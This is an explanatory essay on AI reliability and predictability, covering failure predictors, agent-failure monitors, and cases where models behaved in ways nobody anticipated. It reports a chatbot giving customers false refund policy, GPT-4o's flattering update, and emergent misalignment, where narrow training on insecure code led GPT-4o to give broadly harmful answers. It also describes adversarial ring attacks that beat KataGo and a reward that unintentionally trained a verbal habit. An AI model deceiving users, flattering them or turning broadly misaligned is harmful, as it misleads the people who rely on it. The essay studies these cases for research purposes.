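The alternative is to train a separate model on records of which tasks a system passed and failed. An early comparison used four versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on converting data into a standard format. The GPT-3 models' own confidence produced slightly better Brier scores (0.096 to 0.122) than a small separate predictor (0.125 to 0.144), but the predictor could be applied without running GPT-3. Rejecting cases it gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2% on all cases to 69.2% on those that remained.

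A predictor of this kind is most useful if it can identify a system's validity envelope, the conditions in which operators can expect success. Formally, the envelope is the largest set of cases on which the system's expected performance is at least some chosen level and the predictor's expected loss is no more than some chosen limit. The envelope may therefore grow if developers improve either the system or the predictor.

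PredictaBoard, a benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, measures something similar for pairs of language models and predictors. For each question, the predictor must estimate the probability that the model will answer it correctly, without using the model's answer. An operator could then reject the questions with the lowest probabilities. The accuracy-rejection curve plots the model's accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. The curve stays roughly flat if the predictor is useless but climbs quickly if it is good, because the first questions rejected are mostly ones the model would get wrong.

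The predictably valid region is the point on this curve that gives the largest share of tasks the operator can accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. If the predictor has task histories and the limit is 5%, agent X's region is 90%, because the predictor can reject the one task that the agent always fails. Agent Y's region is 0%, because it has a 10% chance of failing each task, and rejecting some of them doesn't lower the error rate on the rest.

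Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple predictors. Each predictor converted the text of a question into numbers, then used standard statistical methods to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, most pairs were only slightly better than chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. Some pairs had fairly large predictably valid regions when the error limit was 20%, which is a fairly lenient limit because the best model was already 75% accurate. The regions were much smaller at a limit of 10%, and below 5% they were close to zero for every predictor.

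The predictors did even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems from outside their training data. The best pairs also differed from those on MMLU-Pro, so doing well on familiar questions did not guarantee doing well on new ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues intended these predictors as a baseline for others to beat, and the results reflect the weaknesses of simple methods more than the limits of prediction.

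*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works better on unfamiliar questions. The method uses 18 rubrics to rate how much a question demands of the system that answers it. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about where someone with a false belief will look for a marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

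A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers recorded how 15 models answered them. For each of the 15, they trained a predictor on the ratings and an extra measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The ratings can also explain a forecast. If a question demands level 4 in some ability and a model has only reached level 2, it will probably fail for that reason.

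The researchers compared these predictors with two others that worked from the text of the question. One was a language model with extra training for the purpose, and the other used numerical summaries of the words. To test the predictors on unfamiliar material, the researchers left whole tasks or benchmarks out of the training data. The table gives the average AUROC for the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

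| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The language model matched the rating-based predictors on familiar tasks but lost more accuracy on new benchmarks, where predictions from word summaries fell to slightly worse than chance. The rating-based predictors also stayed well calibrated, with an average error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. Each took about four seconds to train on an ordinary processor, while the language model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

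On new benchmarks, AUROC fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their questions missed some combinations of demands and that too few were hard enough for the strongest models. They expect broader training data to close most of the gap, but they have not shown this. The shortage of hard questions probably matters more now, because today's models would fail even fewer of the questions, leaving a predictor fewer failures to learn from.

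### Predicting which task and predicting which run

Researchers have since extended this kind of forecasting to agents. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites forecasts by Ge and colleagues (2026), made before the agent started, that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unfamiliar software tasks. Forecasts based only on the problem description reached 0.786. Other researchers have built monitors that estimate, as an agent works, whether it will fail, often with a reported AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94.

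A high score for a monitor can be misleading, however, because a predictor can get one just by recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from Django, a widely used web framework. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what the agent is doing and gives every run its task's failure rate would assign a 10% risk of failure to runs of the easy task and 90% to runs of the hard one.

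The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs of a failure and a success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor correctly gives the failure the higher risk. One pair combines the easy task's only failure with the hard task's only success, and the predictor gets the order wrong. The other 18 pairs each come from a single task, so both runs have the same predicted risk and the pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.900. Within either task it is 0.500, because the predictor gives every run of that task the same risk.

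Large benchmarks make the problem worse. In the researchers' main collections of runs, pairs from the same task and model account for less than 0.07% of all pairs, so the overall AUROC barely measures whether a monitor can tell a good run from a bad one on the same task. The researchers therefore also calculated AUROC within each task. The table shows their results for about 80,000 runs of a coding agent built on three Llama 3 models. In the table, a turn is one step of the agent's work.

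| What the predictor saw | AUROC across all runs | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Only the failure rate for that task and model | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| The first 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| The first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| The first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The predictor that uses no information from the run has the highest AUROC across all runs. Within-task AUROC rises as more of the run is observed, but slowly. In another collection, with 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, within-task AUROC was still about 0.50 after 20 turns.

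Monitors from other research groups did no better early in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one called Automata and closely reproduced its published overall score, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. Another, EarlyEval, scored between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step. Attempts to predict failure from a model's internal activity averaged about 0.51. Overall, the early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The researchers also found that some earlier tests had given monitors information they would not have in practice. Making a forecast a quarter of the way through a run, for example, requires knowing the run's total length, which itself helps predict whether the run will fail.

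The failures of more capable models were harder to predict. Across 17 models in a third collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models also differed in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. If the pattern holds, better agents will fail less often, but their remaining failures will be harder to predict.

Whether a forecast is good enough depends on its use. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate an operator choosing among 500 coding tasks with a limited token budget. With two million tokens, the operator solved 53 tasks by working through them in rotation, and about 167 by starting with those that another model had often solved relative to the tokens they required. Perfect knowledge of the success rates would have raised this only to 173. The simulated operator knew the average number of tokens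 each task required in advance, which a real one might not, but the result shows that forecasts of difficulty can be useful even when they don't predict the outcome of individual runs.

It is much harder to benefit from stopping runs that seem likely to fail, because every false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. Adding a real monitor to a policy that already chose tasks well did not increase the number of tasks solved. In simulations of monitors of different quality, early stopping began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. These thresholds come from one model's runs on 250 tasks. In the Qwen3-Coder collection, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit at budgets of two to ten million tokens.

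A monitor may do better if it waits before raising alarms. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a system by Wang and colleagues that reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% by restarting runs that looked likely to fail. The system raises no alarms during an agent's first 20 steps, and it is trained partly on signals of how many of the software's tests the agent has passed so far.

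## Whether predictability is part of reliability

Researchers disagree about whether predictability is part of reliability or a separate property. Rabanser and colleagues count it as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats a system's performance and the ease of forecasting that performance as separate quantities, and looks for systems that balance the two well.

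Rabanser and colleagues take their list from industries where a failure can kill people. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Aviation authorities class hazards from minor to catastrophic and set a target probability for each class. Many safety systems switch to a mode with fewer functions but guaranteed safety when uncertainty passes a threshold. Rabanser and colleagues conclude from this that "systems should know what they do not know", so they ask whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. They score this only from the agent's confidence in its finished work, so the score does not change if a user or a separate model can forecast the agent's failures.

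They offer the four dimensions as a working measure rather than a new definition. They think the engineer's definition of reliability does not yet fit AI agents, because it assumes a clear notion of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. For example, people may disagree about whether an agent failed if it reached the right result by an unsafe route. After reviewers' comments, they considered changing the title to present the paper as a work on measurement, but they kept the original because other papers already cited it.

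### Definitions in standards and in the weapons debate

The main international vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), covers reliability and predictability in separate clauses under the heading of trustworthiness. BIS, the Indian standards body, quotes the standard's definition of reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* paraphrases the standard's account of predictability as a property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about the outcome. Predictability in this account therefore requires someone to make the assumptions, while the definition of reliability mentions no observer.

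The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined reliability and predictability for the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended, without malfunctions or unintended effects, and predictability as knowledge of how the weapon will function in any given circumstances, including the effects that will result. Predictability in a narrow sense means knowing the process by which the weapon works, and in a broad sense it means knowing the outcome of using it. The ICRC calls reliability the narrower concept, which almost reverses Rabanser and colleagues' arrangement.

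The ICRC also holds that a weapon can have either property without the other. A landmine may explode every time something heavy enough presses on it, so it is reliable and its mechanism is predictable. But the soldier who lays the mine doesn't know who will step on it, or when. A loitering weapon that searches for enemy radar, a cross between a missile and a drone, has the same problem. It may detect the right kind of signal and strike the source every time, but its user doesn't know which radar it will attack or whether civilians will be nearby.

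In the landmine example, whether the mine is reliable depends on how one describes its function. If the function is to explode under a weight, the mine is reliable. If it is to stop enemy soldiers, a mine that kills a farmer has failed, and the unintended effects the ICRC mentions would count against its reliability. Even under this wider description, though, how often the mine kills the wrong person is a different question from whether anyone can predict whom it will kill.

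*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pairs predictability with understandability rather than reliability. It argues that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Its summary does not define reliability.

Some definitions of reliability include predictability. An online reference entry titled *Reliability* requires a system to behave exactly as its designers "intended and anticipated". Taken literally, this would make a taxi driver unreliable for arriving on time by an unexpected route. The entry also gives the usual definition of reliability as a probability, by which the driver is reliable.

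### The argument for separation

The case for treating predictability as a separate property runs as follows:

1. A system's reliability depends on the system, its task and its operating conditions.
2. Its predictability depends on all of these and also on the predictor, including what the predictor knows.
3. The predictor can improve while the system, task and conditions stay the same.
4. Predictability can therefore rise while reliability stays fixed, so it is not a component of reliability.

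Suppose an agent that reads invoices gets 3% of them wrong, and nobody knows which ones to check. After six months, an analyst notices that nearly all the errors involve invoices in one of two currencies. The errors are now much easier to predict, but the agent still misreads 3% of invoices. Its error rate falls only when the company gives invoices in those currencies to a person. The agent is then more reliable because its operating conditions have changed.

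Reliability can also change while predictability stays the same. If an agent's chance of success on every attempt rises from 10% to 90%, it becomes far more useful, but the best possible Brier score for forecasts of its success is 0.09 in both cases.

Engineering definitions support the first premise. Electropedia lists the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance as examples of conditions that affect reliability, but not an observer's knowledge. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, however, argues that a weapon is reliable only for a given task and a particular user. A trained operator may get dependable results from a system that fails when a novice uses it, and part of the training may be learning where the system fails.

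This does not defeat the argument, because the user is one of the operating conditions. If the invoice company's staff learned about the two-currency problem but changed nothing, their knowledge would not affect the error rate. But it does limit what the argument shows, because the reliability of a person and a machine working together often depends on how well the person can predict the machine, even though the machine's own reliability does not.

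The second premise is harder to defend against Rabanser and colleagues, because in their measure the agent predicts its own failures. An agent's ability to recognise its failures is a property of the agent and doesn't depend on who else observes it. It may also be part of the agent's job. If a company instructs a refund agent to pass doubtful cases to a person, an agent that never notices its doubtful cases fails at its intended function. The argument therefore separates reliability from predictability by users, regulators and outside models, but self-assessment can still count as part of reliability where a task requires it.

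### Perfect success and perfect failure

A system can be predictable without being reliable, since one that always fails is as easy to predict as one that never fails.

The symmetry also holds between the extremes. A predictor that knows only the success rate has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 whether the system succeeds 99% of the time or 1% of the time. High reliability therefore limits how unpredictable success can be, but so does very low reliability. If predictability were a component of reliability, a system that always failed would get a perfect score on that component.

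Under Rabanser and colleagues' scoring, an agent can fail most of its tasks and still get a perfect overall reliability score of 1. This would happen if it solved the same one task in ten on every run, by the same steps and at the same cost, however the tasks were worded and whatever tools broke, and if it also identified exactly which tasks it had solved. They would call such an agent reliable within its limits, but it would fail nine of the ten tasks for a company that needed all ten done.

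Their paper also contains a good reply to the argument from perfection, although they use it to defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy. They point out that a perfectly accurate classifier would also be perfectly fair, since no group could suffer more errors than another. This is of little practical use, because real classifiers make errors and may make more of them for some groups. By the same reasoning, reliability and predictability can coincide in a perfect system and still differ in every system people use.

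### Reliability figures as forecasts

Anyone who quotes a reliability figure to a buyer is making a forecast, because the buyer wants to know how the system will perform. Notes to a railway quality standard, reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, distinguish observed reliability from forecasted reliability. Engineers calculate observed reliability from failures over a past interval. Forecasted reliability expresses their confidence in an item, based on how comparable items have performed and what they know about the item's present state.

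Forecasted reliability requires only that the success rate be predictable. For example, Agent Y's 90% success rate is easy to forecast over many attempts, even though nobody can predict which ones will fail.

Holland Michel (2021) writes in *Known Unknowns* that military systems are liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Commanders can know that such failures will come without knowing when. The failure rate may also be uncertain because, as Holland Michel warns, autonomous systems will not always perform in the field as they did in testing.

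A more philosophical version of the objection is that any probability, and therefore a system's reliability, depends on what the observer knows. The daylight car from the opening example detects 100% of pedestrians by day, 80% at night and 90% overall. Someone who knows the time would use the day or night figure instead of the overall one, but all three are true for every observer because each applies to different operating conditions. Discovering the day-and-night pattern shows which conditions to distinguish and doesn't change the overall figure.

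### Whether only the word is at stake

Safety engineers already plan for foreseeable failures, and the industrial practices that Rabanser and colleagues describe show that engineers want systems to be both predictable and reliable. This is compatible with treating predictability either as part of reliability or as a separate property. When Rabanser and colleagues compare their four dimensions with established engineering terms, they match only consistency and robustness to classical reliability. They describe predictability as the system's awareness of how likely it is to fail. They also acknowledge that their list overlaps with dependability, an older term that covers reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability.

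Much of the disagreement over whether predictability is part of reliability is about words. If a developer publishes a separate score for each dimension, people on both sides can read the same facts from the results. Rabanser and colleagues advise people to look at the individual measures that matter for their use.

The classification matters more when several dimensions are combined into one number, as in Rabanser and colleagues' overall score, which averages all of them except safety. (They report safety separately so that a good average cannot hide a rare catastrophe.) Suppose an agent scores 0.7 for consistency and 0.9 for robustness, and solves half its tasks. If it says it is certain of success every time, its predictability score is 0.5 and its overall score is 0.70. If it learns to say so only when it has succeeded, and to admit every failure, its overall score rises to 0.87, although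 it still solves the same tasks. A buyer who saw only the two overall scores might think the agent had become better at its work.

Unpredictability and unreliability also need different fixes. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues consider this a failure of predictability, because the chatbot gave no sign that its answer might be wrong. A warning would have helped the customer decide whether to check the answer but would not have corrected it, and a chatbot that gave the correct policy would have needed no warning.

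A rule can also have different effects depending on whether it requires reliability or predictability. A weapons rule that required only a low rate of malfunction would permit a mine that always explodes when triggered. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC attributes the ban to the indiscriminate harm that came from not knowing who would trigger them. Predictability also matters to liability for damage caused by AI, which depends on whether the risk was foreseeable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* takes this to mean foreseeable by any diligent method available, and not just by the system or its designers, so an agent's own confidence cannot settle the question.

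Rabanser and colleagues concede that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while working toward something its user does not want. An engineer would not call that agent reliable, since it is not performing its intended function.

### Trust without understanding

A good record may justify trust in a system that nobody understands. The philosopher Juan Durán calls this position computational reliabilism. It adapts an older theory of knowledge, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) applies the idea to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. It names four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: formal checks of the program and its results, robustness tests, the past successes and failures of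 similar methods, and expert knowledge.

People who work on human control of AI reply that trust in a record is not enough. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* quotes Beck and colleagues, who call predictability "a prerequisite for effective human control". The ICRC argues that someone who supervises an autonomous machine has to judge when to step in, which requires some idea of what the machine and its surroundings will do next. The supervisor also needs enough time and a working way to intervene. Some air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off.

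The law of war adds another reason, because commanders have duties that they can hardly fulfil if they cannot foresee what will happen when they activate a weapon. A commander who knows that a weapon strikes the correct type of target 99% of the time still does not know whether the next target is beside a school. ICRC (2026), a newer paper on autonomous weapons, devotes a chapter to the human assessments that the law requires in each context.

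The two sides are partly answering different questions, because Durán's position is about when someone may believe a result and the reply is about when someone may let a machine act. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) accept a version of this distinction for medicine. They argue that a reliable algorithm can justify a doctor's belief in its result, but that the doctor still has to deliberate about what to do for the patient.

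Forecasting a system's behavior, like computational reliabilism, does not require understanding how the system works, because a predictor can learn from past results alone. Someone could therefore accept computational reliabilism and still insist on good forecasts. Computational reliabilism does conflict with the demand for intelligible reasons in Holland Michel's 2020 study, and with the ICRC's view that users need to know the process as well as the outcome.

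Operators can sometimes predict a system's effects well enough by restricting it, even when they cannot predict its individual actions. The ICRC notes that limits on a weapon's task, area and period of operation make the consequences of its use more predictable. If a defensive gun can fire only at incoming missiles over open sea for ten minutes, its operator may not know which missile it will hit first, but can rule out an attack on a town.

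## Systems that reliably do what nobody anticipated

The makers of a strong chess program can be confident that it will win even if they don't know what moves it will play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its exact moves without a machine's help. Anyone who could predict them unaided could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves.

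As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less certain of its next move but more certain of the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor once told him that nobody could write a story about a person of superhuman intelligence.

The probabilities an observer gives to a chess program's moves do not determine whether the observer should expect it to win. Suppose an observer gives each of Deep Blue's possible moves a probability, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. If Deep Blue makes an unlikely move, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas an unlikely move by the random program is probably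 a blunder. The observer can forecast Deep Blue's victory without knowing how it will win, because its programmers built it to win.

The best-known example comes from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In March 2016 it played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators. The program estimated that a human would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. The commentators failed to predict one particular move, as we would expect under Vingean uncertainty. Lee, who had expected to win the match, was also wrong about the result.

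### A dependable way to beat Go programs

Confidence that a program will win can also be misplaced, even when the program is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned to exploit that opponent rather than to play Go well. The second program draws KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring.

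The attacker, which human amateurs can beat, won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end home hardware.

KataGo predicted its own defeats poorly. For most of a typical game against the attacker, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often revised this estimate only one move before losing the ring of stones. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games, then exploited the same weakness without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

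Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They knew it must still have weaknesses, since nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go. As far as they know, nobody had used the ring attack before, although professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019. KataGo's excellent record came from games against opponents who played in ordinary ways. An opponent's style is one of the operating conditions, and the record did not carry over to a style KataGo had never played against.

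In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others by training new attackers against each.

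| Defence | Win rate of a new ring attack | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on more ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences based on training worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. The new attacks used rings of slightly different shapes, which human players find no harder to handle. Another attack in the same study uses no ring and instead tricks KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move. A forecaster could reasonably have failed to predict it, because by 2024 there was good reason to guess that the next successful attack would also use a ring.

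### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The Go researchers were looking for a weakness, but Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues were studying something else when they found emergent misalignment, which they reported in 2025. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears in a language model after extra training on a narrow bad habit. Their co-author Owain Evans described the work to AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, and again in mid-2026 in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

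The team further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model neutral questions unrelated to code, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. It sometimes chose leading Nazis and sometimes chose Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of bad answers was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance and 20% on eight questions the team selected afterwards for their interesting results. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of attempts.

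Betley and colleagues used several comparisons to find the cause. When they trained the model on nearly the same requests with secure code, it gave bad answers at most 1% or 2% of the time. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class, the bad behaviour mostly disappeared. A model they trained to comply with harmful requests also gave very few bad answers to the neutral questions. The cause therefore seems to be the hidden harm to the user, rather than the code itself or a general willingness to help with anything.

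Evans told AXRP that the discovery was an accident. The team had been testing whether models can describe their own habits, and a model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned. Betley wondered whether this was true and began asking it open-ended questions. Before publishing, the team described the experiment to other researchers and asked what they expected, and they did not predict the result. Evans knows of no earlier theory that predicted it. The survey is useful evidence because the team ran it before the answer was public, but Evans calls it "a little survey" and gives no figures.

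This surprise would barely affect predictability scores. If 6% of answers are bad, a forecaster who has never imagined the behaviour and gives it no chance has a Brier score of 0.0600, while one who knows the exact rate scores 0.0564. The difference is tiny because the Brier score treats all failures alike and most answers are still good.

The effect is less regular across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Three others became misaligned in only one run. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could avoid the effect by stopping training early and still keep at least 90% of the skill the model was meant to learn.

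The training data also makes a large difference. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, while *Position* (2026) reports about 5% after training on odd but harmless preferences. These figures are hard to compare because a misalignment rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for calling an answer bad (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that even the length of the training answers can change how easily the effect appears to wear off. Emergent misalignment is real and repeatable, but nobody could give a trustworthy rate for a new model without testing it.

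### Claude in conversation with itself

Unexpected behaviour can be very regular. When two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 talk without a set task, they nearly always discuss consciousness, thank each other with growing intensity and move into spiritual language. Long conversations may end in empty messages or a single candle emoji.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in the model's system card, a safety report it published in May 2025. According to *Claude 4*, an online summary of that report, it occurred in 90% to 100% of open-ended conversations between copies. This range better reflects how often conversations turn toward consciousness and spirituality than how often they pass through every stage, since the silence comes only late.

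In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish recall finding the pattern in experiments with other aims. Fish had let copies of Claude talk freely and planned to sort the conversations by topic and mood, but essentially all of them followed the same path. Both researchers had seen similar conversations online and had assumed that people needed special prompts to produce them. Bowman had tried to produce another kind popular online, full of prophecies about the end of the world, and got almost none.

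Fish was not too surprised that two copies of a model would push each other to some extreme, but would not have guessed that they would so often reach this one. The system card also calls the pattern "unexpected" and says it emerged without intentional training. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* reproduces the passage.

The usual explanation is that training gives Claude a slight preference for warm, curious conversation, and two copies talking to each other amplify it in a feedback loop. Bowman thinks this is about right. But one of the interviewers pointed out that a feedback loop should make the conversations more and more excited, whereas they eventually become calm. Someone who had thought of the feedback loop in advance might have predicted that the copies would express gratitude, but probably not that they would fall silent.

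### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI measured this only because it was investigating users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included.

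The habit was strongest when users had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI traced this to a reward it had used in training to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problem that didn't.

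OpenAI wanted playful language but did not realise that it was specifically rewarding mentions of goblins. It gave the reward only when the Nerdy setting was on, yet mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate when the setting was off. OpenAI's explanation is that a rewarded habit can spread, especially when developers reuse a model's answers as training material.

OpenAI found out why its models kept using words like "goblin" only after GPT-5.5 had begun training, and GPT-5.5 used them even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them. The habit was mostly harmless, unlike the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, but it shows that a developer can train a habit into a model for months without knowing it.

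### Four meanings of "nobody anticipated"

People who say that nobody anticipated a behaviour may mean any of four things, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Meaning | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | OpenAI's goblins | Routine comparison of each new model's language with the last one's |
| Forecasters were asked and erred | The survey on emergent misalignment | Running the experiment instead of relying on expert opinion |
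| A few people had predicted it | An exploitable weakness in KataGo | Paying someone to look for it earlier |
| Only the details were surprising | AlphaGo's move 37 | Plans that do not depend on the details |

A case can move from one row to another. Before November 2024, apparently nobody had asked whether training a model on insecure code would affect its choice of dinner guests. Betley and colleagues then asked other researchers, who answered incorrectly. After publication, some AI safety writers said they had long expected training to generalise in strange ways, which would put the case in the third row.

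This last claim is hard to assess because it is so broad. Almost any odd result would have confirmed it, even a model becoming unusually kind after learning to write insecure code. A forecast deserves more credit if it rules something out or would have led someone to run a particular test. Wang and colleagues' belief that KataGo had weaknesses was also broad, but it led them to build an attacker and use it to find a weakness.

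The second row is also weak evidence of how well experts forecast AI behaviour in general. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance is not necessarily wrong when it happens. The row also covers only one survey about one striking result, and researchers are more likely to mention a survey when its respondents were wrong.

### Whether surprise is only in the observer

A sceptic could argue that these cases show only what people had failed to work out. In a comment on the Arbital entry, for example, a reader argues that Deep Blue follows fixed instructions, so a person could in principle carry them out on paper and predict every chess move.

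The same reader concedes that this would take too long to be feasible. This matters because we defined predictability earlier relative to a predictor with limited resources. Someone at the chessboard without a computer cannot predict Deep Blue's moves, however carefully they think, but someone with a second copy of Deep Blue may be able to predict them easily.

The sceptic has a better case with emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that a fairly simple measurement, made before the harmful training, can predict where the bad behaviour will appear. They recorded the original model's internal activity as it read the training examples and 822 questions from a public chatbot site. For each question, they measured how far the activity was from the average for the training examples. After the training, another model scored the trained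 model's answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were.

Questions that were closer to the training examples drew more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between a question's distance from those examples and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. In the models without the harmful training, it was only −0.07.

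The figure somewhat overstates how well the method would work for a single question. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 similarly distant questions and reported the layer of each model with the strongest correlation. The judging model's scores also agreed only moderately with a human's. Even so, the information existed before the training, and in early 2025 nobody had thought to look for it.

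The sceptic is therefore right that surprise alone does not show a system to be unpredictable. Emergent misalignment surprised people partly because nobody had built a predictor they could have built, while Deep Blue's moves would surprise an unaided person however hard they tried to predict them. But a system's regularities exist whether or not anyone has noticed them. KataGo, for example, was vulnerable to ring attacks before its users knew about them. And a forecast that someone could have made does not help a developer who has to release a model before anyone makes it.

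### Why the next surprise is still hard to predict

Once people know about a regular behaviour, they can predict it by counting how often it occurs. Suppose that 95% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 turn spiritual. A forecaster who gave this a 1% chance each time would have a Brier score of 0.93. After reading a few dozen conversations, the same person could forecast about 95% and score close to 0.05, without understanding why it happens.

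The count may not apply to the next model, though. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests in which Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4, at about 72%, and for Opus 4, at about 35%. The Opus 4 figure is not comparable with the earlier 90% to 100%, because the later tests varied the opening instruction and sorted conversations by topic. For Opus 4.6, the most common topic was "performativity", at about 46%, and about half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were about the conversation itself. Someone who expected Opus 4's successors to talk about consciousness as it did would often have been wrong.

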